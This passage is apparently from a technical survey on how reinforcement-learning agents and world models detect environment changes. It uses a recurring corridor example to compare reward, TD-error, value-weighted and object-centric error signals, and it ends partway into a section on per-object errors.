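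To set the alarm threshold, the researchers resample whole recorded episodes, run the monitor on them, and choose the threshold that gives a false alarm in 5% of runs. In their experiments, false-alarm rates stayed close to 5%.

They tested fixed agents on three simulated tasks (balancing a pendulum, running as a two-dimensional cheetah and walking as a humanoid) after changing the physics or the penalty for movement. Their tests detected every increase in the penalty, usually within a few episodes. On the pendulum, a test on average reward missed the change even when the penalty was tripled.

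The weighting can also mislead. Shortening the pendulum's pole could trigger an alarm in the weighted test even though the average reward rose, because rewards at the most heavily weighted steps fell. With a longer pole, those rewards rose slightly while others fell, and the basic test missed the decline. Running three tests in parallel, including one on the plain average, gave good or reasonable results in every case. This combination is a good default for a deployed agent with a reliable reward signal and a stock of recorded episodes.

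### TD error and value as triggers for adaptation

Kessler and colleagues use TD error to choose among policies the agent already has. Their agent learns several mazes in turn, with a separate output layer (head) for each. At test time it isn't told which maze it is in, so a bandit algorithm tries the heads and favours those with low TD error. With five mazes, the agent scored 0.59, compared with 0.85 when the researchers told it which head to use and 0.01 for a single network trained on all the mazes' data.

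Choosing the head with the highest predicted value failed, probably because a head can predict success in a maze where its policy doesn't work. Choosing heads at random did fairly well, and the bandit clearly beat it in only one of two sets of mazes. In a maze the agent had never seen, every head had a high TD error, so the bandit had no basis for choosing. High error in every head could still be used to detect that none of the agent's existing policies fits.

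Powers, Xing and Gupta (2023), in *Self-Activating Neural Ensembles for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, monitor the accumulated effect of TD errors on the critic. Their agent has several modules, each with its own policy and critic, and stores a frozen copy of each critic. The live critic also predicts the typical size of its own error, u. The agent creates a new module when

V(s) + αu(s) < V_frozen(s)

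Here α sets the tolerance for error. A rise in value only updates the frozen copy. Powers and colleagues say their main assumption is that changes in reward are enough to identify the changes that matter.

On levels from three video games, the method forgot earlier levels less than a standard method that replays old experience, but in one game it failed to learn the last level in all five runs. A single switch between levels also tended to produce several new modules, because the critic adjusted gradually and crossed the limit repeatedly.

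Gradual adjustment also delays the first alarm. If a critic that learns one step at a time has a learning rate of 0.1, each failed push lowers the locked door's value by only 1%. With an allowance of 0.1, the first alarm comes on the nineteenth push. Powers and colleagues also choose a module from the first image of an episode, so their method suits changes that are visible from the start, unlike a locked door that looks the same as an unlocked one.

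*Reinforcement Learning with Brain-Inspired Modulation can Improve Adaptation to Environmental Changes* (Chalmers and Luczak, 2022) multiplies each TD error by the probability with which the agent chose the action, instead of using an alarm. If the agent pushes the door 95% of the time, the TD error from a failed push keeps 95% of its effect on learning, while one from the detour, which it takes the other 5% of the time, keeps 5%. The agent therefore drops a favourite action quickly when it fails but is slow to adopt a new one.

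In a seven-armed bandit whose best arm became the worst every 100 steps, this rule did worse than ordinary learning at first and better later. With many arms it did worse, because the agent spent too long testing alternatives. An agent using the rule would also be slow to adopt a new shortcut, even after finding it.

### When reward comes too late

The main objection to these signals is that they respond only after the agent has started to lose reward. Greenberg and Mannor note that an agent may need to detect a critical failure in less than one episode, so comparing complete episodes can take too long. Their test can run partway through an episode, but the reward still has to fall first. The model car's reward included a collision penalty, which arrived only when the car hit something. Under Sign rule, the TD error of −0.590 is large and immediate, but the episode has already ended.

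Observation and latent errors can come earlier, as they did when the car left simulation, but an agent that responds to them alone can make its own performance worse. Yang detects changes using DreamerV3's dynamics loss, with no reward signal, and responds by discarding most of the agent's old experience. This helped a simulated walker when gravity doubled. When gravity rose by only 50%, a walker that simply continued training recovered to a return of about 900, while one that discarded its old data levelled off at about 716.

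The errors are therefore better suited to different decisions. Most robots can slow down or stop with little downside, so a high observation error is enough reason to do so. Retraining is slow and involves further mistakes, so it should usually wait for evidence of lost reward, unless the first loss could be catastrophic.

| Observation error | Reward or TD error | Possible causes | Reasonable response |
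|---|---|---|---|
| High | Normal | Repaint, or a harmful change that hasn't yet affected reward | Slow down and test important actions |
| Normal | High | A small change in dynamics, such as the socks, or a change in the rewards | Retrain |
| High | High | A faulty joint, or a move from simulation to reality | Stop if it is unsafe to continue, then retrain |
| Normal | Normal | No change, or a change away from the agent's path | Check other routes occasionally |

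The shortcut belongs in the last row. *DARLING* (2026) runs separate change detectors on the rewards and transitions for each state and action, and makes the agent probe at regular intervals to collect data for the detectors. In the corridor, a probe that reaches the new shortcut would trigger the transition detector first, because the reward is still two steps away.

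## Value-equivalent models and value-weighted error

Researchers have applied the idea behind reward error and TD error to world models, training them to predict values accurately even where the predicted appearances are wrong. An engineer with an ordinary world model can instead weight each error in the predicted state by its effect on value.

### When two models are equivalent

Planning with a model repeats one calculation many times. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator T_π gives the expected reward of the next step plus the discounted v of the state that follows:

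T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱 if

T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

Here T_π uses one model's rewards and transitions, and T̃_π uses the other's. One of these models is usually the real environment. The condition doesn't compare next states directly, so a model can predict the wrong next states as long as v has the same average value over them as over the correct ones.

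Suppose v is the corridor's old value function, which ignores the wallpaper. Under Lock, a push at the door is worth 0.9 × 0.656 = 0.590 in the old model but 0.9 × 0.590 = 0.531 in the real corridor. The old model is therefore no longer value-equivalent for a policy that pushes, but it still is for one that always takes the detour. The table gives the results for other policies and functions.

| Policies | Functions | Still equivalent after Repaint? | After Lock? | After Shortcut? |
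|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always detour | Old value function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Always push | Old value function | Yes | No | Yes |
| All policies | Old value function | Yes | No | No |
| All policies | Old value function and wallpaper brightness | No | No | No |

Adding a policy or a function can only rule models out. Grimm and colleagues measure how quickly this happens in an environment with |S| states and |A| actions. With m policies and k functions, none of them a weighted combination of the others, the remaining transition models form a space of dimension at most

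|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

With 10 states and two actions, the limit is 10 × (20 − mk) dimensions. If the set contains two policies that always choose different actions, five functions leave at most 100 dimensions, and ten functions leave none, so only the true model remains. With a single policy, ten functions still leave up to 100 dimensions, because nothing constrains the model's predictions for the action the policy doesn't take. If the agent's network can't represent the true environment, a large enough set leaves no acceptable model.

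### Using limited capacity

Maximum likelihood training makes the recorded transitions as probable as possible, so it spreads a model's capacity over everything that happens. Grimm and colleagues give an example in which this leads to the wrong action. An agent earns a reward of 1 each time it enters a home state, and it always returns home from either of the other states, 2 and 3. At home it can choose action a, which keeps it there with probability 0.6 and otherwise leads to state 2, or action b, which keeps it there with probability 0.4 and leads to states 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4.

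The model has one adjustable number per action, the probability of moving to state 2, and splits the rest equally between home and state 3. For action a, maximum likelihood matches the true probability of state 2, 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for staying home. The value-equivalent model uses a function that is 1 at home and 0 elsewhere, so only the probability of staying home matters. The closest it can get to the true value of 0.6 is 0.5, by giving state 2 a probability of 0.

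| | Probability of staying home, action a | Action b | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6 | 0.4 | a |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3 | 0.4 | b |
| Value equivalent | 0.5 | 0.4 | a |

In the long run, action a earns 0.714 per step and action b earns 0.625, so the agent loses about an eighth of its reward by using the maximum-likelihood model.

The model that is better for acting would work very badly for detecting change by state prediction error, because it gives probability 0 to a transition that happens on 40% of steps with action a. The surprise at that transition is infinite even though the environment hasn't changed.

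Grimm and colleagues also limited the model's capacity, by limiting the rank of its transition matrices, in a 68-state grid of four rooms and a 250-state game of catching a falling ball. Policies planned with value-equivalent models did better at every capacity, especially the smallest. These experiments used the true value functions of random policies, which an agent wouldn't have. But the advantage mostly held with functions drawn at random from those the agent could represent, including on cart-pole with neural networks.

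### Proper value equivalence and MuZero

Value equivalence depends on a chosen set of functions. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) removes that choice by applying a policy's Bellman operator repeatedly, which converges to the policy's value function from any starting function. A model is proper value equivalent for a set of policies if every policy in the set has the same value function in the model as in the environment.

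The proper condition is looser than the one-step condition. Only the true model satisfies the one-step condition for all policies and all functions, but many models can satisfy the proper condition for all policies. Features that never affect value can behave in any way, so the corridor's wallpaper could change colour at every step in the model. One model of the four-room grid gave every policy its correct value even though its agent moved diagonally, which the real grid doesn't allow.

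Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with such a model gives an optimal policy for the real environment if the set includes every deterministic policy. The guarantee can fail if the set omits the only optimal policy. After Shortcut, the only optimal policy takes the new route, which the agent has never tried.

MuZero is a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games by planning with a learned model. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines it by three functions:

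s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)

MuZero learns three functions. The first encodes the observations so far into a latent state, the second predicts the reward and the next latent state for an action, and the third predicts a policy and a value from a latent state. Training runs the model forward several steps along a recorded sequence of actions. It compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the predicted values with estimates from later rewards and search, and the predicted policies with the choices that search made. The loss has no term for reconstructing images or for matching the predicted latent state to an encoding of the real next observation.

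Grimm and colleagues prove that lowering a simplified version of this loss also lowers an upper bound on the proper value-equivalence error, assuming that errors in the value function are fairly smooth. But the proof covers only the agent's current policy. When they added a loss for stored past policies, the median score over 57 Atari games rose by a small but significant amount.

MuZero's original training does not require its predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next image, so a large difference between the two, measured as in the earlier section on latent error, may be meaningless. The meaningful comparisons are between predicted and actual rewards, and between the value the model predicts several steps ahead and the value of the state the agent then reaches.

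### How accurate MuZero's values are

Training with a value-equivalence loss doesn't guarantee a value-equivalent model. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 20 or 30 agents on each of three deterministic tasks: Cart Pole, Lunar Lander and the Atari game Breakout. They ran the model forward along sequences of actions from states the agents had visited, and compared the predicted total reward with the real one.

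For the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily over longer ones. For other action sequences, the error was larger when the agent was less likely to take them. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training were also inaccurate at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later. This was less evident in Breakout, perhaps because the researchers looked only five steps ahead.

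He and colleagues tested how useful MuZero's learned model is for planning by letting the search explore all actions evenly, without guidance from the learned policy, and replacing the value network with random play inside the model. The search worked somewhat on Cart Pole, though much less well than the same search with the true dynamics, and failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. The learned policy normally hides this problem by keeping MuZero's search among actions for which the model is more accurate.

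He et al. caution that their results may not apply to agents trained with additional losses. But the pattern they found would mislead a monitor. An agent that has nearly always pushed the corridor's door estimates the detour's value poorly. When Lock forces it to take the detour, the value error there may be high even though the detour hasn't changed. The engineer should therefore compare value errors with those from equally rare actions before the change, not with the average over all steps.

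### From state error to value error

A model that predicts states, such as Dreamer's, doesn't need retraining to produce a value-based signal. Suppose it predicts ŝ′ and the actual next state is s′. If the difference is small, the value function is nearly a straight line between the two, so

V(s′) − V(ŝ′) ≈ ∇V · (s′ − ŝ′) = Σᵢ gᵢ eᵢ

To first order, the error in value is the sum of gᵢeᵢ over the coordinates of the state, where eᵢ is the error in coordinate i and gᵢ is the value gradient, or how fast the value changes with that coordinate.

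In the corridor, suppose the state is the image and the value gradient is 0.02 at each door pixel and 0 at each wallpaper pixel. Lock makes four door pixels wrong by 0.8, so the size of its value-weighted error is 4 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.064. This is close to the true difference in value between the expected state beyond the door and the actual state in front of it, which is 0.656 − 0.590 = 0.066. Repaint makes 3,000 wallpaper pixels wrong by 0.1, so its value-weighted error is 3,000 × 0 × 0.1 = 0.

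When the old value function is consistent with the old model, the TD error equals the reward prediction error plus γ times this value gap. The weighted sum also shows which parts of the state produced the gap, and in Lock all of it comes from the door.

The result for Repaint depends on the gradient at the wallpaper being exactly 0. Training did not force this gradient to 0, because the wallpaper never varied. A gradient of 0.0002 per pixel, a hundredth of the door's, would give Repaint 3,000 × 0.0002 × 0.1 = 0.06, almost the same as Lock. If the 3,000 gradients had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving about 0.001.

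### VaGraM

*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) turned this weighting into a training loss called VaGraM. Earlier value-aware methods trained the model to minimise the squared difference between V(s′) and V(ŝ′). This works badly with neural networks for two reasons. The model may predict a state unlike any in the data, where the value function is untrained and its output unreliable. Also, any state with the right value has zero loss, so the model can settle on a state far from the true one and get stuck there when the value function changes.

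Their first step was to replace the value function with its straight-line approximation around the real next state, which is in the training data. The loss for one transition becomes

(Σᵢ gᵢ eᵢ)²

This still allows errors that cancel. A model that made two of the corridor's door pixels 0.8 too bright and the other two 0.8 too dark would have a loss of 0. The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which says that the square of a sum of n terms is at most n times the sum of their squares. Minimising that upper limit amounts to minimising

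Σᵢ gᵢ² eᵢ²

This is squared error with each coordinate weighted by its squared gradient. It is 0 only when every coordinate with a nonzero gradient is right.

The squared form also handles Repaint better. With the small wallpaper gradient of 0.0002, Lock scores 0.001 and Repaint about 850 times less, because squaring shrinks many tiny terms more than a few large ones. But a monitor that uses the squared form can't detect a large total effect made up of many small ones. If the new paint does lower the value function's output by 0.06, the agent may act differently, and the signed sum would show the drop.

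Voelcker and colleagues compared VaGraM with the usual maximum-likelihood loss in an agent that learns partly from steps generated by its model. They tested both on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with 16 runs per setting. With the standard network of four layers of 200 units, the two did equally well. With two or three layers of 64 units, VaGraM stayed close to the reference return of about 3,200, while the maximum-likelihood agent lost performance quickly and at the smallest size couldn't keep the robot upright.

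They then added distracting dimensions to the robot's state, which changed in complicated ways but had no effect on the robot or its reward.

| Distracting dimensions | Result |
|---|---|
| 5 | Both losses reached about the original return |
| 15 | VaGraM did much better |
| 20 | Neither kept the robot upright consistently |

The advantage arises because the value function's gradient along the distracting dimensions shrinks as training goes on. With 20 distracting dimensions, the value function couldn't separate relevant dimensions from irrelevant ones in the data available. A monitor that uses the same weights has the same limitation, so early in training, or with a poor critic, its value-weighted error will include much of the irrelevant error that the weights should have removed. The evidence for this advantage comes from one robot whose state was a short list of numbers, and Voelcker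 and colleagues leave images to future work.

### Weights from the old value function

After the environment changes, a monitor needs to weight each error by how much it matters in the new environment, but its weights come from the old one. For Lock this does little harm, because an open door is still worth more than a shut one, but other changes make the weights wrong.

- **Rewards reverse.** In the grid world of Steinparz and colleagues, the rewards for green and red items can swap. If a red item then appears unexpectedly, the old weights count it as a loss although it is now a gain.
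- **A new opportunity appears.** If the agent walks past the new shortcut and sees a gap in the wall, the error at those pixels is real. But the wall never had a gap in training, so its pixels probably have little weight, and the score misses a regret of 0.220 a trip.
- **Familiar states change in value.** Under Sign rule, a failed push costs 0.590 because it ends the episode, but the old value function still gives the shut door its usual value, so the score stays at 0.064.

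In the third case, the monitor can at least add the reward error and treat the end of an episode as a state with value 0. It can't fix the first two cases without learning new values.

The straight-line approximation can also fail when the value function is flat around a fully open door and flat around a shut one, with a steep step between. The gradient is then 0 at both ends, so Lock would score 0 despite a true gap of 0.066. Directly computing V(s′) − V(ŝ′) avoids this and needs no gradient.

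The direct difference can be unreliable because, after a change, the actual state may be unlike anything in training. When VaGraM trains a model, the real next state is familiar and the predicted state may not be. A monitor watching for change often faces the reverse, so it should take the gradient at the predicted state instead. An engineer can compute both the direct difference and the gradient-based error with little compute, and treat a large disagreement between them as a sign that the value function is unreliable.

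### Losses that teach the wrong values

The value function and model may also be wrong before anything changes. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, prove that MuZero's loss and the related IterVAML loss can be lower for a wrong model than for the right one when the model samples its predictions from a distribution.

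The earlier example of a sticking door, which opens on 90% of pushes, makes the problem concrete. An open door leads to a state worth 0.656, and a stuck one ends the trip with nothing. The model predicts that it opens with probability q. The loss draws one outcome from the model, compares its value with that of a real outcome, and squares the difference. In units of 0.656², the average loss is

(q − 0.9)² + q(1 − q) + 0.09

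The first term is the error in the average value, which should be the only one that matters. The second is the variance of the model's own samples, and the third is the randomness of the real door. The first two add up to 0.81 − 0.8q, so the loss is lowest at q = 1, where the model's door never sticks.

If the model continues training on this loss, it will keep predicting that the door always opens until the door opens on fewer than half of pushes, and then predict that it never opens. When the door opens on 45% of pushes, pushing is worth 0.266 and the detour 0.206, so an agent that trusted the model would switch to the detour too early.

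The remedy is to estimate the variance term and subtract it. Two or more predictions per step are enough for the estimate, and the agent can sample them from its own model. The corrected loss is lowest at q = 0.9.

MuZero's loss has a second fault when it also trains the value function. The model's sampled outcome and the real outcome are independent, so the loss sometimes trains the value of an open door towards the result of a shut one, and vice versa. With no other training, both values would end up at the average, 0.590. The value function would then not distinguish an open door from a shut one, and Lock's value-weighted error would be 0. Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the value function with an ordinary TD loss and using the corrected loss only for the model.

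Models that predict a single outcome, such as MuZero's, avoid both faults. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under continuity conditions, such a model can give exactly the right average value even in a random environment. For the sticking door, it would predict a latent state worth 0.590, which never occurs. The real outcome would be 0.066 better than predicted on nine pushes in ten and 0.590 worse on the other. These errors average to 0, so a monitor should add them up over many pushes, as described earlier.

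In experiments on 1,000 small random environments, the corrected loss gave the most accurate values except where the environment was nearly deterministic. On simulated humanoid and dog robots, the correction clearly helped a MuZero-style loss on the humanoid but made less difference on the dog. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic.

Agents trained on values alone didn't learn to do anything useful with the humanoid until they were given an additional loss for predicting the next latent state. Many recent agents based on MuZero also have this loss, so they provide a meaningful latent prediction error as well as a value function to weight it with.

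## When a feature the model learned to ignore starts to matter

Weighting errors by value keeps irrelevant detail out of the monitor's score, but the detail stays in the latent state, where it takes up capacity and can mislead the policy. Task-filtered models use an encoder trained to discard whatever didn't affect the task during training. They perform much better with busy backgrounds, but they can lose features that a later change makes important, such as the sign in the corridor.

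### How a model learns what to discard

One criterion for discarding detail is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to equivalent next states with the same probabilities. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turned this into a training loss called Deep Bisimulation for Control (DBC). It trains the encoder so that the distance between two latent states satisfies

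‖z₁ − z₂‖₁ ≈ |r₁ − r₂| + γ W(P₁, P₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards, P₁ and P₂ are the predicted distributions over the next latent state, and W measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Differences in later rewards also count because the same rule applies to the next latent states.

In a simulated highway drive with clouds, shadows and buildings in view, DBC's final score, averaged over three runs, was 46.8% higher than the next best method's. An encoder trained with coloured circles moving in the background kept working when natural videos replaced the circles.

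*Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (Fu, Yang et al., 2021) introduces TIA, a method that trains two world models side by side. The task model learns to predict reward. The distractor model's loss rises whenever a separate network can predict reward from its latent state, so it learns to leave out information about reward. The two models reconstruct the image together, but the policy uses only the task model. TIA beat Dreamer on simulated cheetah, walker and hopper tasks with driving videos in the background.

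TaskSense, by Islam and Huber (2026), filters the image before the encoder receives it. It divides the image into an 8 by 8 grid, uses the previous latent state to predict how much attention each cell should get, and dims the cells that get little. A penalty on total attention encourages dimming. A second loss requires the model to predict the agent's action from the change between two encoded frames, which keeps the agent's moving parts visible. On six tasks with a random photograph behind the agent at every step, TaskSense averaged 490 and DreamerV3 averaged 397. On plain backgrounds TaskSense averaged 708 and DreamerV3 averaged 777, so filtering lowered the score when there was little to filter out.

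StarWM, Zhang and colleagues' model that lost track of the ball in the ball-in-cup task, also uses attention. It predicts actions and has a contrastive loss that favours content that stays the same within an episode but differs between episodes. The attended content goes into the latent state. A separate residual stream helps reconstruct the rest of the image, and the model drops that stream when it predicts future states. With random video frames in the background, StarWM scored highest on five of six tasks.

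### Sign rule without the sign

A filter based on reward isn't trained to keep the corridor's sign. During training the sign was neither controllable nor relevant to reward, the two properties that Wang and colleagues use to divide information. A value-equivalent model could also drop the sign. DBC's loss pushes the distance between the door with a lit sign and the door with a dark one toward 0, because both led to the same rewards.

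Suppose a model that never encoded the sign is run under Sign rule. The first failed push produces a latent surprise of 7.3 nats, as under Lock, so an alarm on latent surprise goes off. But all of the error is in the door's latent variable, and the latent state before the push was the same as on every successful trip, so nothing in the error identifies the sign as the cause.

The model then retrains on the new pushes. The sign is lit in half of the episodes, so the model's best prediction is that the door opens half the time.

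| Model | Prediction for a push | Latent surprise at a push | Value per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | Door opens | 0 or 7.3 nats | 0.295 |
| Retrained, sign not encoded | Door opens half the time | About 0.7 nats | 0.295 |
| Retrained, sign encoded | Door opens if the sign is dark | About 0 | 0.398 |

The lamp also produces a surprise of 0.7 nats at every step, so the failures now look like irreducible noise. The other signals are consistent with this once the models have converged, because the noise-normalised error averages 1, the members of an ensemble make the same prediction, and the TD errors average 0.

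An agent that can see the sign pushes when it is dark and takes the detour when it is lit, for an average value of 0.5 × 0.590 + 0.5 × 0.206 = 0.398 a trip. An agent that can't see the sign does best by always pushing, which averages 0.295, compared with 0.206 for the detour. It indefinitely gets 0.103 less a trip than the first agent, even though its policy is the best available to it.

If the sign were lit in 70% of episodes, pushing would be worth only 0.177, and the agent without the sign would settle on the detour and earn 0.206, compared with 0.321 for an agent that sees the sign. It would then stop pushing the door and collect no more evidence about when the door opens.

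### Why retraining the heads doesn't help

The dynamics predictor, reward head, value function and policy all take the latent state as input. If the encoder φ gives the same latent state to an image with a lit sign and one with a dark sign, then for any network g

g(φ(lit)) = g(φ(dark))

A larger network or more data doesn't change this. The agent must use the same probability p of pushing in both cases, which earns 0.295p + 0.206(1 − p), with a maximum of 0.295 at p = 1. Memory doesn't help either, because the history contains only actions and latent states without the sign, and the sign is random in each new episode.

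*Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* (Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) defines a representation as sufficient for a task if the optimal policy is the same in any two states that it gives the same code. By this definition, an encoder that drops the sign is sufficient in the original corridor but insufficient under Sign rule, where the best action depends on the sign.

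The encoder itself has to be retrained. Under Sign rule, DBC's target distance between the lit and dark images at the door rises from 0 to 0.9⁵ = 0.590 if the agent pushes in both, so continued training would tend to separate their encodings. This training needs images from after the change, because latent states stored without the images contain no record of the sign.

TIA also assumes that the task model's next state depends only on its own current state and the action, so the task model's dynamics can't use the sign even if the distractor model has stored it. Fu and colleagues concede that this assumption may be too strong, and that their method can't change what counts as relevant at test time.

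The DBC paper also proves that an encoder carries over to a new reward function if everything that affects the new reward also affected the old one. An encoder trained on a walking robot and then frozen supported learning to stand and to run. The paper notes that it would not support picking up objects, because training for walking would lead it to ignore them. Sign rule likewise makes reward depend on something that never affected it before.

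### The trade-off

The problem isn't specific to these methods. It follows from three premises:

1. A signal that ignores cosmetic change must give the same reading whatever the cosmetic features do.
2. The model settles which features to ignore during training, from what mattered in the training data.
3. In those data, some features that will matter later are indistinguishable from cosmetic ones.

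A signal that excludes all currently cosmetic features also excludes some that will matter later, so it can't register a change that appears only in those features. It can still register the consequences, such as a door that stays shut, but not the condition that predicts them, so the agent can't avoid them.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second and third can be disputed, and each proposed solution requires either rejecting one of them or giving up on a signal that is unaffected by cosmetic changes.

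### Keeping the discarded content

A model can store a feature that it ignores when choosing actions. TIA's distractor model and StarWM's residual stream both do something like this, although neither paper uses the stored content to detect change. In such a model, the first premise applies to the signal used to detect a change, and a second signal is used to find the cause.

In the corridor, the search would compare the outcome of each push with every stored feature. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the door and is on or off at random. The chance that it matches the outcome, or its exact opposite, on all n pushes is 2/2ⁿ, which is below 1% after eight pushes. If the stream holds 1,000 such features, the chance that any of them matches falls below 1% after 18 pushes, only ten more. A rule that held only some of the time would take longer to find.

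Fu and colleagues made a similar measurement to check that training had worked. They tried to predict reward from the distractor model's latent state and did about as badly as always guessing the average reward. If the same predictor were retrained after deployment and began to beat the average, some of the discarded content would have started to matter. In the corridor, the predictor would have to predict the whole return, because the reward at the push itself is 0 whether or not the door opens.

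A second stream can lose the sign too. Both models train it to reconstruct images, so a large area, such as a video on the wallpaper, affects its loss more than a four-pixel sign does. Fu and colleagues also warn that the distractor model can end up capturing nothing, or can take over the reconstruction and leave the task model without the information it needs. Saving the raw images from around each push avoids these problems and needs only storage. The engineer can then search the images directly or use them to train a new encoder.

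### Objectives that don't use reward

Another response to the second premise is to choose features using an objective other than reward. Rakelly and colleagues analysed three such objectives, assuming data that cover every state and a model with unlimited capacity.

| Objective | What the latent state must predict | Sufficient for every reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Forward information | The next latent state, given the action | Yes |
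| State-only information | A future latent state, without the action | No |
| Inverse information | The action that connects two latent states | No |

Inverse information fails because reward can depend on things the agent doesn't control. In an example from Rakelly and colleagues, a car's representation may leave out the colour of a stoplight, so the policy may run the light. They prove that also requiring the representation to predict the immediate reward doesn't fix this.

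In "Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?", Rakelly et al. (2021) tested the objectives on a game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained each encoder on 50,000 steps of random play, froze it, and then trained an agent on its output. With inverse information, the agent learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower score, and the fruit's position was hard to recover from the latent state. Adding random coloured circles to the background widened the gap between sufficient and insufficient objectives.

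Predicting actions over several steps captures more, but *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) points out that common methods need a fixed number of steps and so may miss information needed for control. Islam and Huber acknowledge a related limit in TaskSense, which assumes that the features relevant to the task are those that predict the agent's actions.

StarWM's contrastive loss could keep the sign, because the sign stays the same within an episode and differs between episodes. Zhang and colleagues tested an object with the same property, whose position was fixed throughout each episode. With random frames in the background, a probe explained 80% of the variation in its position. With a continuous video, the figure fell to 13%, because the video was also consistent within an episode and displaced the object from the representation. StarWM might therefore keep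 the sign in the corridor but lose it if the wallpaper showed a continuous video. Its 8 by 8 attention grid may also be too coarse for such a small sign. Adding reward to the attention's training, which recovered the ball, wouldn't help, because the sign had no effect on reward during training.

Forward information does keep the sign. The objective is the entropy of the next latent state minus the entropy that remains once the current latent state and action are known:

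H(zₜ₊₁) − H(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ)

The sign is predictable within an episode, so it adds 0.69 nats to the first term and nothing to the second. An encoder that reaches the maximum must therefore include it. The lamp adds 0.69 nats to both terms, so the encoder gains nothing by including it.

However, the encoder must also keep every other predictable feature, including a looping video on the wallpaper, which brings back the problems of a cluttered latent state. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller representation would suffice for every task. If they are right, a model can't be ready for every possible reward function without also storing predictable detail that its current task doesn't need.

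Their guarantee also covers new rewards but not new dynamics. If the door began to lock whenever the lamp was lit, the best action would depend on the lamp, which the forward-information encoder may have discarded.

### General features and encoders that change at run time

A general pretrained encoder such as DINOv2 isn't trained on the corridor task, so that task can't have taught it to drop the sign. But it isn't trained to ignore the wallpaper either, as DINO-WM's strong response to a change of hue showed. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) argues that joint-embedding latent states also typically mix information needed for control with irrelevant detail, and it adds a bisimulation encoder on top to filter out that detail. This would make repair easier after Sign rule if the lower encoder still contains the sign, because only the filter would need retraining.

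In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that training doesn't have to fix what a model ignores. The encoder in their model, ConfigWM, takes a text query along with the image. They trained the encoder on pairs of images that were identical except that one contained extra moving objects resembling the target. Given the crowded image and a query naming the target, it learned to produce features that match those of the clean image.

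The researchers then tested planning on tasks that involved moving between rooms, pushing a block and moving a cube. With eight distracting objects present, ConfigWM kept 83.8% of its clean-scene success rate, while the baselines kept 42.0% of theirs. Training the baselines on scenes with distracting objects didn't reliably restore their performance. When the researchers decoded ConfigWM's latent state for the same crowded image, changing the colour named in the query changed which block appeared.

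But the query has to name the object that matters for the task. Replacing it with a query that named another object in the scene cut average success from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of a random policy. In the corridor, a query for the door would leave out the sign, just as a fixed filter does.

Adding the sign to the query could bring it back without retraining the encoder, but the dynamics model would still have to learn the new rule. Shen and colleagues varied which of several similar objects was the target, so it is still unknown whether a query can also bring in a second, unrelated object. A person or another process would also have to suggest the sign. The search through stored images could do this, because it needs only a record of which pushes failed and what else was visible at the time.

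## Object-centric models that show which object changed

Linking the sign to the door would be easier if the world model represented them separately. An object-centric model divides a scene into objects, represents each one with a vector called a slot, and predicts how each slot will change. This gives a separate prediction error for each object.

### How slot attention divides an image

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced the method that many of these models build on. An ordinary image encoder first produces a feature vector xᵢ for each location i in the image. Slot attention then shares the locations out among a fixed number of slots:

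1. Each slot starts as a random vector, and all slots draw from the same learned distribution.
2. The model computes a match score mᵢⱼ between every location i and every slot j, using learned projections of both.
3. A softmax turns the scores into shares, aᵢⱼ = exp(mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(mᵢₗ). Each location's shares add up to 1 across the slots, so the slots compete for it.
4. Each slot averages the features it has won, uⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ v(xᵢ) / Σᵢ aᵢⱼ, where v is another learned projection.
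5. A small recurrent network combines uⱼ with the old slot to produce the new one.

Locatello and colleagues repeat steps 2 to 5 three times. If there are two slots, and a location on the door scores 3 with the first and 0 with the second, the first slot gets 95% of that location. That slot then resembles the door more closely and gets a larger share of the door's other locations. Because step 4 takes an average, a slot that covers four locations gets an update on the same scale as one that covers 3,000.

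Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot into an image and a mask that marks where the object is visible, then blends the images using the masks. The loss is the error in the blended image. On computer-generated scenes with a few geometric shapes, the slots' grouping scored 98.8 out of 100 for agreement with the true objects.

Slot Attention outputs its slots in no fixed order. SAVi, its version for video, starts each frame's slots from those of the previous frame, so that a slot keeps following the same object. *SOLD* (Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues, 2024) adds a network that predicts the next slots from past slots and actions. Each slot first attends to its own history, which is enough to predict a rolling ball. The slots at each time step then attend to one another, which the network needs to predict a collision.

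### Error per object in the corridor

Traub, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations*, define an error for each slot:

Eⱼ = Σᵢ [Mᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)]² / Σᵢ Mᵢⱼ

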